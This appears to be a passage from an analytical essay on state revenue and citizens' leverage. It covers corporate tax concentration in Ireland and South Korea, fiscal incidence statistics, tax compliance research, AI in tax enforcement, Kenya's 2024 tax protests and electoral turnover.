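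The council does not name the groups. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* estimates from company accounts that Apple's Irish corporation tax in 2024 was about €5.8 billion, Microsoft's €4.8 billion and Eli Lilly's €2.2 billion. If the other seven groups in the top ten paid equal amounts, Ireland's concentration index would be about 0.08, the same as if 12 equal companies paid all the tax. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated only above 0.18. The low score is a poor guide to how much Ireland depends on its largest taxpayers, because a treasury cannot quickly replace the tax from a company like Apple, whereas customers can often switch to another supplier when one closes.

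If Apple had left in 2024, the Irish government would have lost €5.8 billion of corporation tax. Cronin estimates that a technology multinational with 6,500 Irish employees would generate about €500 million in payroll taxes, and Apple has over 6,000. If none of its staff had found other work in Ireland, the combined loss would have been about 5.5% of tax and social contributions.

Companies can also disrupt the public finances without leaving. In September 2026, several multinationals paid early, adding €3 billion to that month's receipts, according to The Irish Times' *State’s tax take boosted by €3bn as multinationals ‘front-load’ payments* (2026). The finance department warned that receipts in November and December would be lower than a year earlier and forecast €34 billion for the year. November receipts then rose by almost €800 million, taking the year's total to €34.7 billion, according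 to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

When the largest taxpayers pay less, other companies sometimes make up the difference. The ten groups that paid most in 2022 paid €2 billion less the following year, but total corporation tax still rose.

### South Korea's chipmakers

South Korea's corporate tax depends heavily on Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, whose memory chips are in demand from the AI industry. Corporate tax fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, when the chip market slumped (박 2026, *법인세 내년 200조원 전망…15년 만에 소득세 넘을 듯*). Corporate tax made up 18.6% of national tax revenue in 2024, and the government expects 28.5% in 2026 and 37.1% in 2027 (임 2026, *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'*). It would then exceed income tax for the first time since 2012.

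The two companies' share is harder to establish. Their filings show that they paid 8.5 trillion won in 2025, according to 세계일보's *반도체 호황 덕에 나라 곳간도 ‘풍성’*, which is about 10% of that year's corporate tax. They paid another 11.2 trillion in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). Analysts at the brokerage KB Securities expected them to pay 50 trillion won or more in interim tax later in the year, according to The Korea Times' *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (2026). If so, they would pay about 45% of corporate tax in 2026, close to the share of Ireland's top three. Even the past figures conflict. 박 reports that the companies paid no corporate tax during the slump, but their filings show 1.3 trillion won in 2024, which may include tax paid abroad or for earlier years.

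Samsung and SK hynix are Korean companies with large factories at home, so the government has more reason to fear a slump in the chip market than to fear that they will leave. So far, rising profits from AI have increased South Korea's tax revenue from work as well as from companies. The finance ministry expects 152.4 trillion won of income tax in 2026, about 20 trillion more than it first forecast, partly because chip and financial companies paid larger bonuses, according to The Korea Times' *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom* (2026).

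### Do large taxpayers have a hold over policy?

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in market economies. Governments need companies to invest and hire, because voters punish governments for slumps. Officials therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment, even if no company lobbies or threatens them. Political scientists call this influence structural power, and it is hard to measure because a policy that officials never propose leaves little trace. Lindblom was mainly concerned with jobs and growth, but a government that relies on a few companies for tax has another reason to please them.

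Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, has studied when this power works. With Raphael Reinke, he compared the 2008 bank rescues in Britain and the United States. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could refuse the British government's capital. Strong American banks relied on their home market and its regulators, so US officials could press them to accept a rescue they did not want. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that managers tend to win when voters give an issue little attention.

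Apple's tax dispute seems at first to be strong evidence of structural power. In 2016, the European Commission decided that Irish tax rulings had given Apple illegal state aid and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. That was nearly twice the corporation tax Ireland had collected from all companies in 2015. Ireland and Apple both appealed, and they won in the EU's General Court in 2020 but lost in its Court of Justice in 2024.

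The government said that it had given Apple no special treatment and that the Commission was interfering in national tax policy. Parliament voted to support the appeal. Even if these reasons were sincere, structural power may have played a part, since in Lindblom's account officials come to see what business needs as the national interest. The outcome is better evidence than the stated reasons. The EU court did not depend on Apple's taxes and could make Ireland collect the money. Apple remained Ireland's largest corporate taxpayer afterwards, but it had little to gain by leaving because the ruling concerned past arrangements.

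The global minimum tax shows more clearly how companies' alternatives affect their power. In July 2021, Ireland refused to join about 130 countries that backed a rate of "at least 15%" for large multinationals. It joined that October, after negotiators dropped "at least" and Ireland secured assurances that smaller companies could keep paying its 12.5% rate. Under the agreement, if a multinational with Irish profits of €100 million pays €12.5 million in tax, Ireland can collect a top-up of €2.5 million, and if it doesn't, other countries may. Staying out would therefore have risked losing that money to other governments, and a company would have gained less by moving to another low-tax country.

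Ireland received its first top-up payments in 2026. The finance department expects up to €5 billion from the higher rate in 2027 and about €3 billion a year after that. Cronin (2025), in *More revenue and more concentration*, estimates that a 15% rate would have increased corporation tax by 18% on average between 2018 and 2022, and that activity in the Irish economy would explain almost none of the increase. The tax would also have become more concentrated. So the agreement made it harder for companies to threaten to leave, but it also increased the revenue Ireland would lose if one left.

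The companies' home government can weaken such agreements too. In January 2026, almost 150 countries agreed to exempt US-based groups from the rules that let other countries collect a top-up tax when a low-tax country does not charge one. Ireland can still charge its own top-up, but the exemption gives companies more reason to move to a country that has none. The change followed pressure from Washington, so it is better evidence of the US government's power than of any single company's power over Ireland.

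The order of events also counts against the idea that reliance on company taxes drives Irish policy. Ireland began exempting export profits from tax in the 1950s, long before the treasury relied on multinationals, and corporation tax still raised only 4% of tax revenue in 1984. The need for jobs, Lindblom's original mechanism, may explain the early policy. The companies don't benefit from public inattention either, at least on the headline rate. *The battles over corporation tax are not over* (McDonnell, 2023) describes fierce debate about the policy in Ireland and abroad.

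The political scientist David Vogel raised a broader objection, pointing out that American companies lost many fights over regulation around 1970, even though the government needed their investment then too. The government's dependence on companies therefore cannot by itself explain when they get their way.

Irish voters can replace their government, but any new government would face the same gap in the budget if a large taxpayer left. A government can more easily refuse a company's demands if it has not already committed the tax revenue to hospitals and pensions. Ireland plans to save only 13% of its corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. The council estimates that without the receipts it considers excess, the government would run an underlying deficit of almost €11 billion in 2026. South Korea plans to put its windfall from chips into a new fund and keep 104 trillion of the fund's 162 trillion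 won in reserve in 2027.

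## Do households fund the state or live on it?

When large companies pay more of a country's tax, its households as a group can receive more from the government than they pay. A household's net fiscal incidence is what it receives from the state minus what it pays, once economists have assigned every tax and benefit to someone. This balance depends heavily on statisticians' choices. Even when everyone accepts those choices, it is a poor measure of citizens' leverage, although people may seem to live on the state and have little to bargain with if most of them receive more than they pay.

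### From wages to final income

Since the 1930s, researchers have studied who pays for government and who benefits from it, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures this in five stages, illustrated here with an invented family of two parents and two schoolchildren.

| Step | Pounds a year | Income after this step | ONS's name for it |
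|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | | 40,000 | Original income |
| Add cash benefits | 2,000 | 42,000 | Gross income |
| Subtract direct taxes, such as income tax | 10,000 | 32,000 | Disposable income |
| Subtract indirect taxes, such as VAT | 6,000 | 26,000 | Post-tax income |
| Add schools and health care | 20,000 | 46,000 | Final income |

The family pays £16,000 and receives £22,000, so it is a net recipient by £6,000. If the statistician counted only taxes and cash benefits, it would be a net contributor by £14,000. The statistician values services at what the government spends on them, not at what the family would pay for them. A pay rise for teachers would therefore raise the family's final income even if the children learned nothing more.

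In the year to March 2024, 53.3% of people in the UK lived in households that received more in benefits and services than they paid in taxes, according to the ONS's *Effects of taxes and benefits on UK household income* (2025). Adjusted for household size, the average income of the richest fifth of people was 12.2 times that of the poorest fifth before taxes and benefits, and 3.3 times after taxes, benefits and services. The share of net recipients rose by 0.7 percentage points in a year, mainly because cash benefits grew, so a minister can increase it by raising pensions. The survey leaves out people in care homes and homeless people, and only about 4,200 households supplied the spending data for the last two steps of the income calculation.

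The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, as part of a household's income before transfers, because people contribute to these programmes while they work. The ONS instead counts the state pension as a cash benefit. Retired couples with the same pension can therefore look self-supporting in US statistics and dependent on the state in British ones.

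In 2022, the poorest fifth of American households had an average income of $26,200 before transfers and taxes, and the richest fifth had $412,600, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's summary of CBO data. The poorest fifth paid 1.4% of that income in federal taxes, and the richest fifth paid 23.2% (Watson and Kraschel, *After Pandemic Relief Ended, CBO Shows Federal Taxes Remained Progressive in 2022*). Public health insurance for people on low incomes equaled 48% of the poorest fifth's income before transfers, up from 9% in 1979, according to CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). Most of that money goes to hospitals, doctors and insurers.

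The richest fifth of households paid 70% of federal taxes in 2022, up from 55% in 1979. The top 1%'s share of those taxes rose from 14% to 27%, while its share of income before transfers and taxes doubled from 9% to 18%. The federal government now relies more on rich households largely because they receive a larger share of income.

The Commitment to Equity project, founded by Nora Lustig at Tulane University, applies a similar method to developing countries. In *The Distributional Impact of Fiscal Policy in South Africa* (2015), Inchauste, Lustig and colleagues estimated that taxes, cash grants and public services reduced the country's Gini coefficient from about 0.77 to 0.60. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all the income. Britain's coefficient fell from 0.476 to 0.268, so South Africa was more unequal after redistribution than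 Britain was before it.

Taxes and transfers can leave poor people worse off. Higgins and Lustig (2016) studied 17 developing countries in *Can a poverty-reducing and progressive tax and transfer system hurt the poor?* In ten of them, the system reduced poverty overall, but at least a quarter of the poor paid more in taxes than they received in transfers. Nearly everyone who buys things pays consumption taxes, while cash programmes miss many of the people they are meant to help.

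### Choices that change the answer

Suppose the invented family's younger child leaves school. The family loses £2,000 of child benefit and £15,000 of schooling, and becomes a net contributor by £11,000 although its taxes have not changed. A yearly figure therefore depends partly on how many people are in school, sick or retired that year.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, simulated whole adult lives to remove this effect. According to a Nuffield Foundation summary (2019), 36% of people received more in benefits than they paid in tax in a single year, but only 7% did over their adult lives. The IFS found that more than half of the redistribution moves money between periods of the same person's life. These estimates exclude public services and business taxes. Including services would probably raise both percentages, since most people use schools and hospitals.

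In Britain, 90.1% of people in retired households are net recipients. Only about one person in six lives in such a household, but excluding them lowers the overall share of net recipients from 53.3% to 45.8%.

The ONS's lists of direct and indirect taxes leave out corporation tax, so these figures assign none of its cost to households, although it helps pay for services that the ONS does count. This omission makes households look more dependent. If the invented family bore £3,000 of corporation tax through lower wages or higher prices, its net gain would halve. Economists disagree about how much of the tax to assign to households. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, in *Revenue Estimates and Distributional Analyses*, assigns some of the cost to workers only in the longer run. The US Treasury Department (2021) assumes that part of the tax falls on nobody in the long run and spreads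 the rest evenly over income from work and ordinary income from capital. The Concord Coalition's *Will President Biden Raise Your Taxes* notes that the share falling on workers could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the theory.

Public goods such as defence are harder still to allocate, because nobody can say how much each household uses them. Assigning everyone an equal share would make poor households look like larger recipients. If the benefit of defence rises with the property it protects, most of it goes to the rich. CBO leaves out defence, roads and public schools. It also counts benefits from state and local programmes for people on low incomes but subtracts only federal taxes, which makes American households look more dependent on the state than they are.

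Borrowing lets a government give households more than it takes from them, and most published figures ignore who will eventually repay the debt. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours lower taxes, used CBO data to compare federal taxes with all the benefits that CBO counts, including Social Security. Its paper *Federal Fiscal System Is Very Progressive* (Hodge 2024) concluded that the bottom 80% of households received more than they paid in 2021. The federal deficit that fiscal year was about $2.77 trillion, or roughly $21,000 for each of 131 million households. The last two columns below show Hodge's result recalculated with households charged for the deficit, first in equal amounts and then in proportion to their market income.

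| Average per household, 2021 (thousands of dollars) | Market income | Net gain, Hodge | Deficit shared equally | Deficit shared by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 15 | +33 | +12 | +31 |
| Second fifth | 40 | +25 | +4 | +18 |
| Middle fifth | 70 | +16 | −5 | +4 |
| Fourth fifth | 117 | +1 | −20 | −18 |
| Richest fifth | 403 | −87 | −108 | −154 |

The group of net recipients shrinks from the bottom 80% of households to the bottom 60% or 40%. Pandemic relief made 2021 an extreme year for both benefits and borrowing. According to the Tax Foundation, benefits and taxes together raised the poorest fifth's income by 216% that year, compared with 126% in 2019.

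### Why the balance is a poor guide to leverage

Net incidence combines what the government would lose if a household stopped paying with what the household would lose if the government stopped providing, though the two matter separately for leverage. The invented family pays £16,000 and receives £22,000. Its neighbour, who has no job, pays £2,000 in VAT and receives £8,000 in benefits and services. Each receives £6,000 more than it pays. If the family stopped working, the treasury would lose most of the £16,000, and an employer would lose its staff. If the neighbour stopped shopping, the treasury would lose only £2,000, which it had itself paid out in benefits.

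Many net recipients work, so the 53.3% is not the share of British people whom the government could do without. In the United States, even in the poorest fifth, the average household gets most of its income before transfers and taxes from work. If the invented family lost its wages to automation and received a government payment of the same size instead, it would be in much the same position as its neighbour.

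*Index of Economic Dependence on the State (IEDS)* (Aspe and Pina, September 2026) aims to measure how much people rely on the state. It scores 51 mostly rich and democratic countries on the state's role as an employer and provider of income, a customer and subsidiser of companies, an owner of companies, and an issuer of permits. New Zealand scores lowest, at 39, and Turkey highest, at 93. The publisher is Fundalib, the Spanish Foundation for the Advancement of Liberty, whose president's foreword calls state overreach "a grave disease". That outlook shapes the index, which treats pensions and slow building permits as the same kind of problem.

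Each of the four areas has a stated weight of 25%, but permits alone contribute 52 of Brazil's 92 points, more than equal weighting would allow. The permit scores also draw on the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which the bank discontinued in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. The area on jobs and transfers is the most relevant to leverage. Finland, France, Denmark and Sweden score highest there, and Indonesia and Peru lowest. Relying on the state for income is evidently compatible with a strong democracy, but all four of the high scorers also collect a great deal of tax from workers.

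### Recipients who vote

People who live on government payments are vulnerable to changes in government policy, as young people in the Gulf found when public jobs became scarce. But in a democracy recipients can punish politicians who cut their benefits, and pensioners have done so effectively. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security turned older Americans into a political force. It gave them money, free time and a reason to pay attention, and they went from voting less than younger people in the 1950s to voting more. Poorer pensioners, who usually take little part in politics, were especially active in defending it because they relied on it most. In 1981, President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 96 votes to 0.

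British pensioners won a similar fight. Nearly all of them had received a winter fuel payment until 2024, when the Labour government limited it to the poorest. In June 2025, after heavy losses in local elections, the government restored it to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000. Pensioners' taxes had little to do with this, since nine in ten of them live in households that receive more from the state than they pay in tax.

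Other recipients have done worse. *Lessons of Welfare* (Soss 1999) compared Americans on disability insurance with mothers who received cash aid for poor families. The mothers dealt with caseworkers who could question them and stop their payments, and many concluded that complaining to any part of government was pointless. They voted less than people on disability insurance. In 1996 Congress replaced their programme with one that limited how long families could receive aid.

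The tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025 followed the same pattern. It slowed the growth of health insurance and food aid for people on low incomes and gave people over 65 a new tax deduction. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the poorest three-tenths of households would end up with less, according to the Washington Examiner's *One big, beautiful benefit for everyone*, an opinion article that supported the bill.

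People in an automated economy have reason to care how their income would reach them. Pensioners have an advantage that these people might lack, because most workers expect to draw a pension and regard it as something they have earned. People living on a payment funded by a few machine owners could not make that argument, though they would have far more votes than the owners.

### Broad and narrow programmes

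In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality*, Korpi and Palme (1998) argued that benefits for everyone help the poor more than benefits aimed only at them. A £30 billion programme that pays everyone the same gives the poorest fifth £6 billion, which is more than they would get from a £5 billion programme paid only to them, and the middle class will defend it. Among 11 rich countries, those that targeted benefits most narrowly had smaller benefit budgets and reduced inequality less.

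The pattern has not held up well. Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2013), in *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited*, used newer data on more countries and no longer found that targeting went with less redistribution. Some governments have combined generous budgets with payments that favour the poor. Comparisons of a few countries also cannot separate the design of a benefit from the strength of the unions and parties that won it. And a targeted benefit may have more potential defenders than it seems. About a fifth of people in the UK report receiving one of the main means-tested benefits for working-age people at any one time, but more than half do so over 18 years, according to the IFS's *Who benefits from benefits?*

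Alaska is a closer test, because it pays people from oil wealth and taxes them little. Its voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund since 1982, starting at $1,000. In 1999, politicians asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and about 83% said no.

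That support did not fully protect the dividend when oil prices fell. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full amount. Dunleavy then vetoed more than $400 million of other spending in 2019, including money for the state university, and faced a campaign to recall him from office. The legislature has mostly refused to pay the full dividend since. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as the first one, but was worth less than a third as much after inflation.

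Alaskans therefore made cutting the dividend politically damaging, but they did not prevent the cuts, and defending the dividend put them in conflict with neighbours who wanted the money for public services. They are also in a safer position than people would be in a country that had automated most of its work, because they live under a federal constitution, most of them earn wages, and those who dislike Alaska's choices can move to another state.

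## Paying tax without being forced

Household accounts show how much people pay the state, but not whether they could have refused. A government that withholds tax from wages needs people to keep working, but it doesn't need them to agree to pay. One that relies on people to declare their income and send in the tax also needs their cooperation, which they can withdraw without leaving their jobs.

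### Why cheating looks like a good bet

Most economic work on evasion starts from Allingham and Sandmo's *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In their model, a person decides how much income to declare by comparing the tax saved with the chance of an audit and the penalty that would follow. If the penalty is proportional to the tax evaded, as in most later versions, cheating pays on average when

p × (1 + f) < 1

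Here p is the chance that an audit uncovers the evasion, and f is the fine as a share of the evaded tax. A person who is caught pays both the tax and the fine.

Suppose an American translator saves $2,500 in tax by hiding $10,000 of freelance income on which she owes 25%. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits her and proves fraud, she owes that $2,500 plus a 75% penalty, or $4,375. The IRS audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns, but even at a 1% audit rate she would lose only about $44 on average. The chance of an audit would have to reach about 57% before she did better by reporting the income. At current audit rates, a model in which people weigh only these gains and losses predicts that everyone will cheat at least a little, including cautious people, because hiding a few dollars risks almost nothing.

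The IRS (2024) projected that Americans paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. Either people have reasons to pay besides fear, or the chance of being caught evading tax is much higher than the audit rate.

Margaret Levi, a political scientist, developed the first explanation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She called the behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance because people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. People keep paying as long as they trust the government to keep its promises and other taxpayers to pay their share. Enforcement helps partly by reassuring honest people that others are not getting away with cheating. One of her cases is Australia, where compliance weakened in the 1970s as avoidance schemes spread among the well-off.

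This exchange need not involve a parliament or any other say in government. Taxpayers may settle for decent services and fair treatment, and their leverage comes from the cost of collecting tax from people who stop cooperating. Consistent with this, *When rules become discretionary* (Fjeldstad and Sjursen, 2026) reports from surveys of Tanzanian businesses that trust in the tax authorities depends mainly on fairness, service, transparency and confidence that other firms are paying. But these are firms' answers to interviewers, and their tax bills might show something different.

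### What employers have already reported

The best evidence for the other explanation comes from Denmark. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) sampled more than 40,000 income tax filers for *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The following year, they sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters warning of a likely or certain audit.

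The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and pension funds had already reported to the tax office. On income that people reported themselves, the audits found evasion of around 40%, and the true rate was probably higher because auditors can miss cash payments. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, the total detected evasion rate was only about 2%. The warning letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but didn't change how much of their other income they declared.

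American figures show a similar divide. Taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy but misreport about 55% of income on which the IRS receives little or no information, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The 1% in the translator's calculation therefore doesn't apply to most workers. A computer can compare an employee's return with the employer's record, which puts the chance of detection close to 100%, so the standard model predicts honesty even without trust.

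An employer and its staff could still agree to report lower wages and split the savings. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) explains why large companies rarely manage this. The company needs accurate records to run its business, many employees can see them, and any employee might expose the scheme after a quarrel or by accident. If each employee has a 2% chance of doing so in a year, a firm of five has a 90% chance of keeping the secret that year, while a firm of 200 has less than a 2% chance. Governments therefore became able to collect high taxes as more people went to work for large firms, even where audits were rare and fines were low.

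The same reasoning suggests that automated companies would be harder to tax. A company that earns billions with 20 employees has few people who could expose any tax evasion, although its banks and customers would still have records of its payments.

### The part that people choose

Some people pay tax without enforcement, and economists call their motives tax morale. *Tax Morale* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2014) defines the term broadly to include nonfinancial reasons for paying and behaviour that the standard model cannot explain. It distinguishes several mechanisms, including a sense of duty, a wish to give something back for what the government provides, and the influence of other people's behaviour. It concludes that tax morale matters, but these mechanisms call for different policies. Better services might persuade someone who pays in return for them, but would do little to persuade someone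 who pays because the neighbours do.

A small local tax levied by the Protestant church in Bavaria is a rare example of payment without enforcement. The church had not checked whether members paid the right amount, and about one in five paid at least what they owed. That share is far above the zero that the standard model predicts, but too low to fund a country. Church members may also feel a stronger duty to their church than to a tax office.

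Britain's poll tax shows what can happen when taxpayers lose this willingness. In 1990, the Conservative government replaced the local property tax in England and Wales with a charge that was the same for every adult in a council area, apart from reductions for people on low incomes. Scotland had made the same change a year earlier. Councils had to find and bill each adult, because no employer deducted the charge from wages. The average share of tax evaded rose from a few percent to more than a tenth. In March 1990, a protest in London turned into a riot. Margaret Thatcher, who had championed the tax, lost office as prime minister that November, and her successor replaced the tax in 1993.

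*Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2023) uses the poll tax to test a model in which evading becomes less shameful as more people do it. If the model is right, evasion should build up over time and then take years to fall after the government withdraws the unpopular tax. Local council records are consistent with this. The poll tax was also easier to evade than a tax on houses, because people can move or stay off the register, so some of the jump in evasion reflects opportunity as well as anger. But opportunity alone does not explain why evasion stayed above its old level under the property-based tax that followed.

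### What the indicators can show

Surveys measure attitudes to paying tax most directly. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In Africa, Afrobarometer asks whether the tax authorities always have the right to make people pay. It has also asked why other people evade tax. In Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and South Africa, the most common answers were that taxes were too high or unaffordable, according to a World Bank blog post. In each country, 8–11% said the system was unfair, a similar share said the government wasted or stole the money, and 9–16% blamed poor services.

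The post points out that people are probably more willing to talk about compliance than to comply. A worker whose employer deducts the tax can also condemn cheating without giving anything up. These questions are more useful for tracking whether trust in one country is falling than for estimating how much revenue depends on that trust.

The tax gap measures how much tax people and businesses owe but don't pay on time. In the US it was $696 billion for 2022, of which the IRS expected to collect $90 billion eventually. The IRS based its estimate of taxpayers' behaviour largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and projected it forward, so its finding that voluntary compliance held steady at 85% is partly an assumption and would barely reflect a recent loss of trust. The IRS was due to update the figures in late 2025 but had still not done so in September 2026 (Bell, 2026, *IRS delays release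 of latest Tax Gap amount*). The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, estimates in *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) that the country's tax gap was 6.4% of the tax due, or £59.2 billion, in the year to March 2025. The gap has fallen from 7.5% in 2005–06, but HMRC has revised its estimate for 2022–23 by more than that, from 4.8% at first to 5.7% and now 6.6%.

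Defiance accounts for less than half of the British tax gap. HMRC attributes 35% of the gap to carelessness, 16% to error and only 12% to evasion, so deliberate evasion costs less than 1% of the tax due. Estimates of intent are very uncertain, though. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, estimated in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud. Reilly reports in *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* that Bisignano objected that the GAO's definition of fraud was too broad.

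The share of revenue that employers withhold shows how much tax never passes through taxpayers' hands. American employers sent in almost 67% of the $5.3 trillion that the IRS collected in fiscal 2025, according to PayrollOrg's *IRS Data Affirms Payroll's Vital Role in Nation's Tax System* (2026). The IRS still counts this money as voluntary compliance. A high withheld share means the government depends heavily on people working but less on their consent to each payment.

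Withholding may itself rest on consent, since voters can reject monitoring. In 2021, the US Congress dropped a proposal to make banks report the total flows through customers' accounts after a public outcry. Danes may accept one of the world's most thorough reporting systems because they trust their government with it. Even so, most Danish wage earners could withdraw that consent only by persuading parliament to change the law, not by refusing to pay.

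### Telling trust from monitoring

Two invented countries, Lakeland and Moorland, have the same tax gap but rely on consent to very different degrees.

| Per 100 crowns of tax due | Lakeland | Moorland |
|---|---|---|
| Employers withhold and pay | 90 | 40 |
| People owe on income they declare themselves | 10 | 60 |
| People pay on income they declare themselves | 5 | 55 |
| Total paid | 95 | 95 |
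| Share of self-declared tax paid | 50% | 92% |
| Loss if everyone who could refuse did so | 5 | 55 |

The last row measures a government's reliance on consent better than the tax gap does. Calculating it requires the tax due on each kind of income, which tax authorities that run random audits can estimate. It is an upper limit on that reliance, since a government facing mass refusal would try to seize some of the money.

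Moorland's high rate of payment could still come from fear, which its tax office could test by repeating the Danish experiment. If letters warning of an audit led people to declare much more, fear would account for a good part of what they usually pay. If the letters changed little, people might be paying out of trust or habit, or because they already expected the tax office to detect any underpayment. A sudden loss of trust would help distinguish these explanations. After a corruption scandal or an unfair tax, payments that depend on trust should fall even if the tax office checks as many returns as before, while withheld taxes should hardly change.

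The United States is running a crude version of the reverse test. In fiscal 2025, IRS revenue from audits fell by 35% to $6.5 billion, and by January 2026 the agency had almost 10,000 fewer audit and collection staff than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026). Total revenue still grew by 4.2%, but this is weak evidence about trust, because audits directly bring in about 0.1% of federal tax and withholding continued as usual. The income that self-employed people declare once they realise audits are rarer would be more telling. Measuring it requires new random audits, and the results would fit naturally in the delayed tax gap estimates.

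### Kenya's 2024 finance bill

In 2024, Kenya's government proposed new taxes, including VAT on bread and a yearly tax on cars, to raise about 346 billion shillings ($2.7 billion). Young people organised protests on social media, without any party leading them, and complained about corruption and politicians' spending as well as the cost of living. The government dropped the taxes on bread and cars, but the protests grew. On 25 June, parliament passed the bill. Demonstrators broke into the parliament building, and police shot at them. The next day, President William Ruto refused to sign the bill. By the start of July, Kenya's human rights commission had counted 39 deaths in the protests.

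As Levi's account predicts, the protesters' complaints reflected doubt that the government would keep its side of the exchange. But their leverage came from disorder and the president's wish to avoid more of it, not from withholding tax, since shops and phone companies would have collected much of the money.

The concession was also partial, because parliament passed other tax increases in December 2024, some of them similar to measures in the abandoned bill. The government's 2025 finance bill relied less on new taxes and more on collection. One clause would have given the tax authority wider access to personal data, but members of parliament removed it after objections about privacy. A government that cannot win consent for higher taxes has good reason to monitor people more closely so that it can collect more of the tax they already owe.

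### Tax enforcement with AI

AI could move countries like Moorland closer to Lakeland by making it harder to hide income that no employer reports. Software that compares tax returns with bank records, property registers and online sales would raise the chance of detection without more inspectors. The published evidence so far is mostly about which cases officials choose to examine. Johnson, who set up the IRS research programme, says the programme uses machine learning to identify underreported tax more accurately. Bisignano has said he will rely on better data and technology to narrow the tax gap. The Treasury's inspector general, TIGTA (2025), planned to review how well the IRS uses such technology in audits and collection.

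Not all automation in tax offices is AI. Tax offices were posting computer-generated letters long before machine learning. IRS revenue from collection work rose by 17% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, mainly because the agency resumed automated notices that it had paused on and off since the pandemic, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* (2026). The IRS sent 3.2 million of these notices to people who had not filed a return, after sending none in fiscal 2023.

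Britain's tax authority, HMRC, confirmed in August 2025 that it uses AI to search the social media posts of people it is investigating for tax crimes. It is also recruiting 5,500 more compliance staff, so it evidently does not expect software to replace them soon. HMRC says that non-compliance is becoming harder to tackle with traditional approaches alone.

Closer monitoring may make honest taxpayers more willing to pay if it catches rich evaders whom auditors used to miss. But Fjeldstad and Sjursen warn that where courts and other checks on government are already weakening, digital tax systems can strengthen surveillance and make it easier to single out particular firms. Revenue there may hold up for a while as trust declines. They recommend regular independent surveys of how taxpayers experience the system, which could detect the decline before it shows in the revenue figures.

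## Voting governments out

People who cannot avoid a tax can still vote against the government that imposed it. This leverage could in principle survive a large fall in the state's need for workers, since people without jobs can vote too. Its strength depends on whether a government that loses an election actually has to leave office, and on how much the way it governed affects its chance of losing.

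### How often incumbents lose

Counting defeats requires deciding who the incumbent is and what losing means. For *Electoral Turnovers* (2022), Marx, Pons and Rollet gathered results for presidential and parliamentary elections worldwide from 1946 to 2018 and could identify an incumbent in 2,489 of them. They record an electoral turnover when the governing side loses a presidential election, or when the largest party in parliament loses first place. They record an executive turnover when a leader from another party takes over the government. Denmark had an executive turnover without an electoral one in 2011, when the governing Venstre party remained the largest with 26.3% of seats but the leader of the Social Democrats became prime minister.

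In the 1990s, the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues made turnover part of the definition of democracy. *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, 2010) uses a version of that definition. Voters must elect the legislature and, directly or through an elected body, the chief executive. More than one party must compete, and power must have changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. The last rule is included because observers can't tell whether a ruler would accept defeat until that ruler loses. Malaysia's governing party won the first two elections after independence but fell short of a majority in 1969. It then closed parliament and rewrote the constitution, so the paper classes the country as a dictatorship. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed from 1955 until they lost in 1993 and let the opposition take over,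 so the paper classes Japan as a democracy throughout.

The rule misclassifies a democracy when a popular party keeps winning fairly. Botswana had held eight multiparty elections by the time Cheibub and colleagues wrote, and the same party had won them all. Most observers thought the elections were free and fair, but the rule classifies Botswana as a dictatorship. The dataset flags such cases so that researchers can reclassify them. In a real democracy, a governing party with an 80% chance of winning each election has a 17% chance of winning eight in a row. If its chance each time is 90%, that rises to 43%. The party finally lost in Botswana in 2024, which under the same rule makes the country a democracy retroactively, at least back to a 1997 reform that lowered the voting age and set up an independent electoral commission.

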